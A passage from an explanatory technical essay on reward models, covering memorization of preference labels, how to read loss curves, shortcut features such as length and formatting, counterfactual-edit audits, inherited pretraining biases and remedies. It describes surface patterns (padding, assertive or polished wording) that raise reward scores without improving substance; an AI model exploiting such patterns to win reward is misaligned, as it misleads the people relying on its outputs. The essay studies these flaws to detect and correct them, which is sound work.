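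A perfect fit does not show that a network has failed, either. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical review of the debate that followed, explains that many networks fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Why they do so remains disputed, but the review gives a firm result for noisy labels. If even the best possible classifier would be wrong on a share q of new labels, a model with no training errors must have an error rate at least q higher on new data than on its training data.

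Suppose an AI labeler's choices are partly random, so that nobody could predict more than 80% of its labels on new pairs. A reward model that fits all its training labels will then be at least 20 percentage points less accurate on new pairs than on its training pairs. A larger dataset would not close this gap if the model still fit every label.

### Repeated passes over preference data

Preference data is easy to memorize because most responses appear in very few comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, whose true scores are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. A should beat C 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that C wins their only comparison.

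If C does win, training can keep lowering the loss by raising C's score further above A's. With C ahead by 5, the training loss on that pair is 0.007, but the expected loss on new comparisons of A and C is 3.66. With C ahead by 10, the training loss is almost zero and the expected loss doubles to 7.31. If A and C had equal scores, the expected loss would be 0.693. The error also affects the choice of response, because C now has the highest score of the three.

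This example fits a separate score to each response. A neural network scores responses by shared features, which limits overfitting, but it still happens in practice. Wang and colleagues found that performance on training and validation pairs improved at almost the same rate during the first epoch. In later epochs, performance kept improving on the training pairs but stalled and then declined on the validation pairs.

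Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a more severe failure. The company's reward models memorized so heavily that a second epoch on the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse" in performance. Cohere published no figures for the collapse, but it changed the training to avoid it. It first trained the reward model on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, for a single epoch, and then on about 350,000 better ones. Other reward models had relabeled the 4 million pairs, so most of the final training labels came from models, and the training also used soft labels. If the collapse occurred on similar data, neither soft labels nor model-made ones were enough to prevent it.

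Repeated epochs don't always do so much harm. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, trained some reward models for five epochs and reported no significant drop in held-out accuracy. Their held-out loss may still have risen, because growing overconfidence on wrongly ordered pairs raises loss without changing accuracy.

### What reward models memorize

These results show that reward models memorize, but not which pairs they memorize. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorization of each pair in two sets of human preferences, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). The question about the South African president comes from PRISM.

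For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to others held out for testing. They then calculated each pair's counterfactual memorization:

memorization = average probability given to the human's choice by models that trained on the pair − average probability given to it by models that did not

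Suppose a person chose the short answer about February. If models that trained on this pair give that choice a probability of 0.95 and models that did not train on it give 0.35, the memorization is 0.60, and most of the confidence comes from having seen the label. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, the memorization is 0.02, and the models would have predicted the choice without the label.

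The models trained for three epochs, and the training loss dropped sharply at the start of the second and third, when the models began to see pairs they had already trained on. Held-out accuracy was highest after the first epoch. By the end of the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer watching only the training loss would have thought the reward models were improving when they were getting slightly worse.

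To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers recorded 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and refusals, along with information about the users and the models that wrote the responses. They then trained a small network to predict memorization from the differences between a pair's two responses, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They found three main patterns.

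**The models memorized easy pairs.** PRISM users scored each response from 1 to 100. The models became very confident about training pairs in which the user had scored one response far above the other. On held-out pairs, the size of the user's preference made little difference to the models' confidence except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would recognize obvious cases by general rules and save memorization for difficult ones. They suggest that increasing the margins on easy pairs is a safe way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss, much as in the ten-pair example.

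**The reward models memorized how the datasets were made.** In PRISM, the feature that best predicted memorization was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had learned to favor some language models' styles, so they had to memorize the pairs in which a person preferred a response from a less favored model. In Community Alignment, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. The dataset's creators had recruited almost all of these users in a separate second wave, and neither their English nor their topics differed noticeably from those of other users.

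**The models overapplied simple rules.** On held-out pairs, they strongly favored longer, more complex responses and those that complied with the request. They relied on these rules less for pairs they had trained on, because they had memorized many of the exceptions. In many of the most memorized PRISM pairs, the person had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word.

The third pattern is the strongest reason not to treat a falling loss as evidence that quality was learned. A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers might next be trained on the pair about February, which is labeled in favor of the short answer. It can lower its loss by memorizing this pair, and others like it, as exceptions while still scoring long, wrong answers highly everywhere else.

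The finding about easy pairs is less secure. For PRISM, the researchers added a loss term that varied with the strength of the user's preference, which may have helped create the pattern. They did not use this term for Community Alignment, but they had to estimate preference strength from how much users agreed about the same prompt. A reward model can't fit conflicting labels for the same two responses, so low confidence on pairs that users disagreed about was partly unavoidable.

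The analysis is also correlational. The recorded features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. Five held-out runs per pair give only a rough estimate of memorization. The main reward model had 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted about 2% of them. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorization.

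Verhoeven and colleagues did not test AI-labeled data. They note that a labeler's existing biases could make a reward model rely on shortcuts either more or less. A consistent AI labeler might leave fewer arbitrary exceptions to memorize, but if it nearly always prefers longer responses, length predicts its labels even more reliably. Both effects remain plausible until someone repeats the experiment with AI labels.

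### Labels that are predictable for the wrong reason

A reward model can also predict new labels well without memorizing anything or judging quality. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak author, headings predicted the label as well as correct answers did, so a reward model that learned to detect headings would have lowered its loss on new pairs too.

In what may be an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of their training pairs with the strongest preferences, measured by the average margin across ten reward models. The training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose. They concluded that the model had learned surface patterns that happened to separate these easy pairs, but they did not identify the patterns, and memorization of a small dataset could produce the same curves. Softening the labels improved validation performance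 even though it kept the training loss well above zero.

Training loss can also fall when the labels are wrong. Suppose a faulty script swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair. Changing the sign of every score reverses every margin, so scores that fit the correct labels would fit the swapped ones equally well after a sign change. The training loss would fall much as usual while the reward model learned to give worse responses higher scores. If the script had also swapped the held-out pairs, the held-out results would look normal too.

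A biased labeler reverses only some of the labels. In this example, the labeler chooses the long, wrong answer on 60% of pairs like the February one. A reward model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 has an expected loss of 1.055 on these pairs. If training lowers that probability to 0.40, which matches the labeler's preference exactly, the expected loss falls to 0.673. The loss falls because the model has become worse at recognizing correct answers.

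### The single-epoch reply

Developers who train for only one epoch have a good argument that memorization does not explain the falling loss. The software calculates the loss on each batch of pairs before using them to adjust the model. During the first epoch, the model has never seen those pairs, so each batch is a small test on held-out data, and the training curve estimates the held-out loss.

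The loss on a single batch is a noisy estimate. If the loss varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 64 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12. Averaging over 100 such batches reduces the margin to about 0.012, which is precise enough to show real progress. That average reflects the model as it was during those 100 batches, so the average over the last part of the epoch best describes the finished model.

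Memorization can't explain a fall in training loss during the first epoch, because the model has not yet seen the labels in each new batch. If the labels were coin flips, the expected loss on each new batch could not fall below 0.693, however large the network. The image networks in the study by Zhang and colleagues began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data. So if the loss falls well below 0.693 within the first epoch, the reward model has learned something that applies to new pairs.

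The reply also answers part of the objection about margins. Overconfidence raises the loss on new pairs, so a falling loss in the first epoch, when every pair is new, means that the predicted probabilities are improving. If the ten pairs in the earlier table had been new, the drop from 0.410 to 0.221 would have been a real improvement in the predicted probabilities, though not in accuracy.

However, even in the first epoch, a new pair may contain responses that the model has already seen in other pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's labelers ranked several responses to each prompt, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairs. Nine responses, for example, form 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because later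 batches repeated responses that it had already learned to rank. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch prevented this and improved both accuracy and loss on held-out data. This precaution is more important with AI labels, which are so cheap that developers may be tempted to label every possible pair.

A first-epoch curve can also fall because the data changes. In its second stage, Cohere gave its most trusted pairs a label of 0.999 and trusted ties a label of 0.5. The lowest possible loss is 0.008 for those pairs and 0.693 for the ties. If a dataset has more ties near the beginning, the curve will drop later even if the model learns nothing. Shuffling prompts at random avoids this.

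Even under ideal conditions, the single-epoch reply does not address shortcuts or labeler errors, because the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones and the same labeler judged them. If the chosen response in every pair is both correct and longer, a reward model that responds only to correctness and one that responds only to length could have identical losses on every batch. The next section describes how a length-only scorer and edited responses can help tell them apart.

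### What a loss curve is good for

A loss curve is still useful for checking the training process. A new reward model usually gives the two responses in a pair similar scores, so the loss should start near 0.693. If it stays there, the learning rate may be too low, or the labels may have no pattern the model can find. Sudden jumps can mean that the learning rate is too high or a batch is corrupted. Developers can also compare two settings by their first-epoch curves, as long as both runs use the same pairs in the same order.

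These readings assume that the software reports the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Verhoeven and colleagues, for instance, added a penalty that kept scores near zero. The usual reference points don't apply to a total that includes any such added term.

With repeated epochs, memorization can appear in the loss curve as a sharp drop at the start of each new epoch, or as a training loss below the entropy floor derived earlier. That floor is 0.500 for a labeler whose usual choice has a probability of 0.8 on every pair. If the training loss on many hard labels from this labeler is 0.30, the model has memorized chance outcomes, since no general rule could predict them that well.

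The test works only for hard labels that record one random verdict per pair. If the labeler always gives the same verdict on a pair, or if the developer rounded its probabilities, the labels contain no randomness and the floor is zero. With soft labels, the loss on each pair can't go below that label's own entropy, so even a model that has memorized every label can't get below the average entropy. In that case, developers have to look for a growing gap between the training loss and the held-out loss.

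A developer can estimate the floor for random verdicts by having the AI labeler judge a sample of pairs twice, independently. By a standard inequality, the floor is at least 1.39 times the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ. If the verdicts differ on 20% of pairs, the floor is at least 0.28, and a training loss clearly below that is a sign of memorization. The true floor may be higher, so a loss just above 0.28 does not rule out memorization.

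Held-out loss is the natural next measurement. It shows when to stop training, but not how the reward model will behave when a policy is trained to raise its scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that, in one set of small reward models, minor differences in validation loss did not predict which models would be robust to that training. A later section covers this problem.

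The table lists what each common measurement can establish. The training and held-out pairs both have AI labels unless the table mentions human labels.

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Training is fitting the labels. In a first epoch on unrelated pairs, it also estimates held-out loss. Below the entropy floor, it reveals memorization. | After the first epoch, whether the model can predict any new label |
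| Held-out loss | The model's probabilities match the labeler's choices on new pairs of the same kind, without too much confidence. | Whether the model relies on shortcuts, and whether the labeler was right |
| Model-labeler accuracy | The model orders a known share of new pairs as the labeler does. | Whether its confidence is justified, whether it relies on shortcuts, and whether the labeler was right |
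| Model-human accuracy | The model orders a known share of the tested pairs as people do, including pairs on which the labeler and people disagree. | Whether the model relies on features that merely go with people's choices, and whether those people were right |

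## Telling quality apart from features that go with it

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs can reveal memorization, but not a bias toward longer answers if the AI that labeled those pairs has the same bias. To find out whether the model learned anything about quality, developers need test pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one.

### What counts as a shortcut

A feature of a response is a shortcut for a reward model if it correlates with the label in the training data, changing it alone does not change which response is better, and the reward model's score depends on it. Length can correlate with the label without being a shortcut. If longer answers win because they contain more of what users asked for, a reward model that responds to that content will rightly favor longer answers.

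Suppose every pair in a dataset has one answer under 100 words and one over, and the labeler picks the longer one in 70% of pairs. A program that only counts words could score every long answer 0.85 and every short one 0. It would then match the labeler's choice in 70% of held-out pairs from the same source. Its margin of 0.85 is the log-odds of a 70% label, so its expected loss would be 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a program that gives every answer the same score. Its accuracy would not look suspicious, since the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on human preferences reached only 65% to 72% at their best.

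A real reward model may rely partly on a shortcut and partly on quality itself. The table gives results for two hypothetical models on 1,000 held-out pairs from this dataset.

| | Longer answer won (700 pairs) | Shorter answer won (300 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Model B | 98% | 55% | 85% |

Model B is close to guessing whenever the shorter answer won, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. Splitting the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer won is easy, but the results can be misleading, because pairs that the shorter answer won may be harder for other reasons. The split is also impossible if the longer answer won every time.

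RM-Bench, a public benchmark, deliberately varies whether the correct or the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The correct answer does in its easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in its hard pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It scored the correct answer higher in 91.3% of the easy pairs and 41.3% of the hard ones. Guessing would get about 50% of the hard pairs right, so style was often outweighing correctness.

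### Edits that change one thing at a time

Developers can use counterfactual edits, which change one property of a response and keep the rest, to test whether a reward model scores the short answer about February higher because it is correct. The score should stay the same when they remove a heading or a redundant sentence, since neither edit affects correctness, and fall when they change "28" to "29", which makes the answer wrong.

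The table shows both kinds of comparison for two invented reward models. Both models give the original pair the same two scores, with a margin of 0.8 between them.

| Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct (original) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Long and wrong (original) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Short, edited to be wrong | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Long, edited to be correct | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The first model subtracts only 0.1 for an error but 0.7 for length, so it scored the short answer higher because it was short. The second subtracts 0.9 for an error and almost nothing for length. The original pair could not distinguish the two models.

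Liu and colleagues turned surface edits into two measures. They leave the rejected response alone, edit the chosen one, and calculate the margin again:

margin change = |margin before the edit − margin after it|

preference flip = 1 if the margin after the edit is below zero, otherwise 0

Suppose the AI labeler chose the long answer about February, and the reward model scores it 1.5 and the short one 0.9, a margin of 0.6. Removing the heading and bold type lowers the long answer's score to 1.1, which reduces the margin by 0.4, to 0.2, without flipping the preference. Removing only the padding instead lowers the score to 0.7, which reduces the margin by 0.8, to −0.2, and flips the preference. Over the two edits, the average margin change is 0.6 and the flip rate is 50%. The reward model's preference for the long answer depended on layout and padding. These edits don't show that the long answer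 is wrong, because that requires an edit to its meaning.

A margin change of 0.4 matters a great deal when the margin is 0.6 and very little when it is 6. Tripling all the scores would also triple the change without affecting any choice, so comparing margin changes between reward models is unsafe without adjusting for scale. The flip measure has a different problem: it counts pairs that the reward model already ordered against the label, as long as the margin stays negative. A developer who wants to know how often edits reverse a choice should count only pairs whose margin was positive before the edit.

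### How much harmless changes matter

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering 26 public reward models, some of them general language models acting as judges. It changes pairs from RM-Bench in ten ways. Five affect the prompt, such as adding typing errors or a meaningless web link at the end, and five affect the responses, such as using synonyms or translating the text. For each pair, it compares the probability the reward model assigns to the better response before and after the change. This detects shifts that counting reversed choices would miss, such as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60.

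To test whether an average fall could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the individual differences many times and counted how often this gave a fall as clear as the real one. They also corrected for running many tests. The table shows how many reward models had a significant fall on the chat pairs.

| Change | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Responses translated into another language | 22 |
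| Key words in the responses replaced by synonyms | 20 |
| Random web link added to the prompt | 13 |
| Random username added to the prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 |
| Responses put into structured Markdown | 9 |
| Responses made longer and more detailed | 4 |

Four models showed no significant fall under any of the ten changes. The web link is the clearest evidence of a problem, because it alters neither response and is unrelated to the request. Translation is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a reward model trained mostly on English may be less able to judge other languages, though that would still be a weakness.

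The other 22 models may still prefer length, despite the low count for longer responses. Zang and colleagues' definition applies the change to both responses in a pair. If both get longer, a preference for length raises both scores and mostly cancels out. Detecting it requires lengthening one response at a time.

Math and code pairs were much less affected than chat and safety pairs. The weaknesses also seemed to affect training. The researchers took five reward models with small falls and five with large ones, and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of changes. The larger a reward model's falls in the audit, the more often the policy trained on changed data lost to the one trained on clean data (a rank correlation of −0.88). However, the sample had only ten models, and picking them from the two extremes tends to strengthen such a correlation.

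### Searching for the worst case

The audit measured typical reactions to changes chosen in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead reports a search for edits that would reverse a reward model's choice. The researchers took pairs that the model had ordered correctly, found the words that most affected its scores, and had GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the preference flipped. In a second test, they added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five such combinations on each pair.

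The table gives the share of correctly ordered pairs that flipped in Anthropic's harmlessness data.

| Reward model | Rephrasing | Added warning and endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 36% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 33% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53% | 76% |

These rates measure how often the search found a damaging edit, not how often ordinary rewording changes a verdict. They still matter for reinforcement learning, because training also reinforces whatever wording raises the policy's score. The added sentences are a less convincing test, because a reader who sees a warning that an answer is misleading may reasonably prefer the other answer.

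The study also examined the reward models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts this activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. On the harmlessness data, a small classifier given these features distinguished rephrased pairs that had flipped from original ones 92% to 95% of the time. The same classifier was right 51% to 56% of the time when given the raw activity. This suggests that the rephrasing activated an identifiable set of features. But when Claude rephrased the pairs instead of GPT-4o, accuracy for the one model tested fell from 95% to 73%, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize GPT-4o's rewriting.

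Adjusting scores based on these features corrected some of the errors without retraining the reward model. For the Skywork model built on Llama, it restored the right order in 81% of the test pairs flipped by added sentences, but in only 21% of those flipped by rephrasing. The adjustment also reversed 4% to 6% of the unedited pairs that the model had ordered correctly.

### Finding features that nobody listed

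Audits of this kind only find weaknesses that someone thought to test for. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two scored responses and propose what the reward model had rewarded. They checked each proposal by editing the responses. If the proposal is right, adding the behavior to the lower-scored response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower its score.

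Proposals from the trained explainers passed both checks 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Those from GPT-4o, which had no such training, passed 35% to 38% of the time. More than half of the explanations that sounded plausible failed at least one check, so a developer who reads a few pairs and guesses why the reward model ordered them as it did is likely to be wrong often.

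One example resembles the February pair. The prompt asks for v in the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is −1. One response solves the problem in numbered steps and gets 24. The other gives only "v = 4" and a confidence of 95%. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the worked solution 4.8 and the brief one 2.4, although both are wrong. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the brief answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Showing the steps usually makes a math answer better, but here the reward model gave a higher score for steps that led to the wrong result.

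From 50 response pairs scored by the same reward model, the researchers identified six patterns that could raise scores without improving the substance:

- padding that repeats the content
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- more assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" is an example of polished wording. Some of these patterns would be hard to find by counting words or headings.

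### When an edit changes more than intended

These tests assume that the edit changed only one thing, but a language model may change other things too. In an example from He et al., the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored response is muddled, stating at one point that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". To make the response more direct, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also added a plain, correct answer that the original lacked, so the rise doesn't show that the reward model values directness. The edit in the other direction isolates directness better, because it only moved the denial from the start of the better response to the end. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

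Developers can reduce the problem by restricting the edits. DynaCF uses fixed rules instead of free rewriting, and its edits to math and code have to keep every number. These rules make the edits safer but limit them to simple features. People can also check a sample of the edits. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method that looks for surface patterns in training data, then has a language model edit them out of examples to test whether a text classifier relies on them. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Those edits were to pairs of short sentences, and longer responses give an editor more chances to change something else.

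A third method, RATE, which He and colleagues cite from earlier work, accounts for the editor's own effect by rewriting each response twice. Suppose a long answer scores 1.5 and a shortened version scores 1.1. The apparent effect of length is 0.4, but the editor may also have made the text blander. So the developer has the editor lengthen the shortened version again, and this twice-edited answer scores 1.3. The shortened and re-lengthened versions have both been through the editor, so the 0.2 difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of length, provided that the editor's side effects are similar in both directions.

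The most direct check for preference data is to have people compare the edited pair again. If their preference switches to the other response, as the reward model's ranking did, the edit changed the quality and the model's new ranking is correct.

Another objection is that length is sometimes part of quality. In the PRISM pair about the South African president, deleting the advice to check a recent source would shorten the better answer but might also make it less useful. Liu and colleagues agree that a longer chosen response isn't necessarily harmful, as long as it is still preferred after the extra wording is removed. Two edits of equal length can separate the effect of length from that of content: one adds a sentence that repeats what the answer already says, and the other adds a sentence with relevant new information. A reward model that responds to content should raise its score only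 for the new information, while one that responds to length will raise it for both.

Even an edit that changes only one feature cannot always show whether that feature makes an answer better. For example, people may want a friendly tone in a message of condolence but not in a legal summary. A test can show that tone changes the score, but the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent must decide whether it should.

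### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

Developers often compare reward models on public benchmarks, but a high score rules out a shortcut only if that shortcut fails on the benchmark's pairs. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, for example, always picking the shorter response would score well.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of their method to RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark with six subsets. A language model proposed surface patterns and wrote a short piece of code for each one to check every response for it. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

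In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label every time they occurred. In the subset that tests whether responses stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure rather than particular words, mainly the length and formatting of rejected responses. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality subset, as did teacher-style openings in the math subset. Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 even in the ties subset, which was designed to be neutral. Only the subset on following precise instructions had no significant pattern among the 95 candidates.

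These associations show that a reward model could improve its accuracy by using shortcuts, but not that any reward model does, because the researchers tested none on this data. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and refusals tend to contain apologies. But a scorer that detected only the apology would rank those pairs just as well as one that detected the danger.

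Training data alone can't show which shortcuts a model has learned, as the researchers found with ordinary text classifiers. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns in the training data passed the statistical tests. When the researchers edited the patterns out, BERT's predictions shifted significantly for nine of them and RoBERTa's for six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no detectable effect on either model, though only 27 edited examples were available to test it. Two models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same data, so developers have to test each reward model separately.

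### What a reward model brings from pretraining

Both pretraining and preference labels shape a reward model. It starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and preference training changes it only partly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the effects of pretraining in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

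They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Then they compared how the models ranked two groups of words from a list used in psychology. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Across 27 positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. On 27 negative questions, about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

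The differences between the Gemma and Llama reward models were large enough to affect the top answers. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

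Christian and colleagues traced the difference back in two steps. First, they checked the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, assigned to the same words before any reward training. The two models already differed in the same way, in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

Then they compared the language models across all tokens. In theory, training a policy with a reward multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts like a reward that would turn one model into the other. Very rare tokens can have extreme ratios that never affect what a model writes, so the researchers weighted each one by its average probability:

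weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a token, and q is the probability that Llama gives it. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion.

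To see whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two close. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models showed a large difference even after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved the difference too.

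An inherited preference of this kind need not correlate with the labels in the training data, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense defined above. It probably survives because few training pairs depend on a choice between love and freedom, so training does little to change it. For the same reason, neither more careful label checks nor held-out accuracy would reveal it. A developer could find such preferences by starting two reward models from different base models, training them on the same labels, and examining the responses they rank differently.

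The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers to unusual questions. Earlier tests with slightly longer answers gave similar results, but the effect on the full-length responses that policies write is still largely unmeasured.

### Training remedies

DynaCF uses its measures to change how much each pair counts in training. It multiplies the flip rate by a penalty, adds the average margin change, and subtracts the total from 1. It then multiplies the pair's loss by the result, or by 0.1 if the result is lower than that. In the example with an average change of 0.6 and a flip rate of 50%, a penalty of 0.5 would give a total of 0.85, so the pair's loss would be multiplied by 0.15.

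On RM-Bench's hard pairs, this raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Both results are still close to chance. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. Overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% when Liu and colleagues updated the weights throughout training, but fell to 66.4% when they calculated them once, before training. Weights calculated that early can't reflect which pairs teach the model shortcuts, because it has not learned any yet.

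He et al. instead created new training pairs by keeping the chosen response and inserting one of the six patterns into the rejected one. They then trained existing reward models further on these pairs. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of general preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such patterns.

| Reward model | Before | After general data | After targeted pairs |
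|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of each gain came simply from additional training, whatever the data. Without the control, each gain would have seemed to come entirely from the targeted pairs.

If padding appears only in the rejected responses of such pairs, it predicts the label perfectly, and the reward model can learn a new shortcut, penalizing padding instead of ignoring it. Adding the same padding to some of the chosen responses would remove that signal. Developers could also pair a response with a copy that has only surface edits and give the pair a soft label of 0.5, for which the best margin is zero. This works only if the edits leave the quality unchanged.

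A third approach favors responses that address the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone. Responses that address the prompt should make this easy, while flattery and padding, which could appear in any response, should not help. They added the difference in reconstruction error between the two responses to the margin in the Bradley-Terry loss, which leads the reward model to give lower scores to responses with larger errors. This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 83.2% to 86.8% on the original RewardBench.

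The reconstruction error was lower for the original response than for a stylistically altered copy in 87.7% of test pairs. But it did no better than guessing at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so it measures relevance to the prompt rather than quality. Refusals of harmful requests can look irrelevant by this measure, and Lu and colleagues had to switch it off for pairs in which the chosen response had a much larger error. It would also help little with the February pair, because the long, wrong answer addresses the question as directly as the correct one.

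## Whether reward model accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

The remedies for shortcuts mostly aim to make a reward model more accurate on labeled pairs. Developers expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy, but the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained policies with both human and AI labels, and the more accurate reward model did not reliably produce the better policy.

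### Four reward models and their policies

In one study, reward models trained on human labels matched held-out human preferences more often than those trained on AI labels. But when raters directly compared summaries from the policies trained with these reward models, they preferred each policy half the time. For helpful dialogue, the gap in reward model accuracy was wider, yet raters preferred the AI-feedback policy 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

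Both summary policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline they started from, averaging 161 and 164 characters against 132. Raters may favor longer summaries, so the researchers fitted a curve that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used its prediction for summaries of equal length. The table covers four summarization reward models from the study.

| Labels used for the reward model | Model-human accuracy | Policy's win rate over the baseline | Win rate adjusted for length |
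|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, plainest prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Reward model accuracy varies by 13 points, but the length-adjusted win rate varies by only two. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that the curve captures how length affects raters. It also removes some real improvement if the longer summaries covered more of the post.

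The most striking pair is the two PaLM 2 L reward models. When raters compared summaries from both policies, they preferred those from the less accurate reward model's policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. The labels behind that policy had agreed with humans slightly more often. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two policies. Results also varied between rounds of evaluation. In the round that compared these two, the policy trained with the detailed prompt's labels beat the baseline 67% of the time (63% adjusted), compared with 71% in the table, so a four-point difference between policies could easily be noise.

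An experiment outside language models had a similar result. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human and computer-generated preference labels in simulated standing, walking and running tasks. The two kinds of label did not have to agree closely to produce policies of similar quality. Human labels gave better policies early in training, but synthetic labels gave better ones by the end. Keeping only the examples on which the human annotators strongly agreed made no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence about language models, because controlling a simulated body is very different from writing, but it shows that the loose link is not limited to text.

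### Why the link is loose

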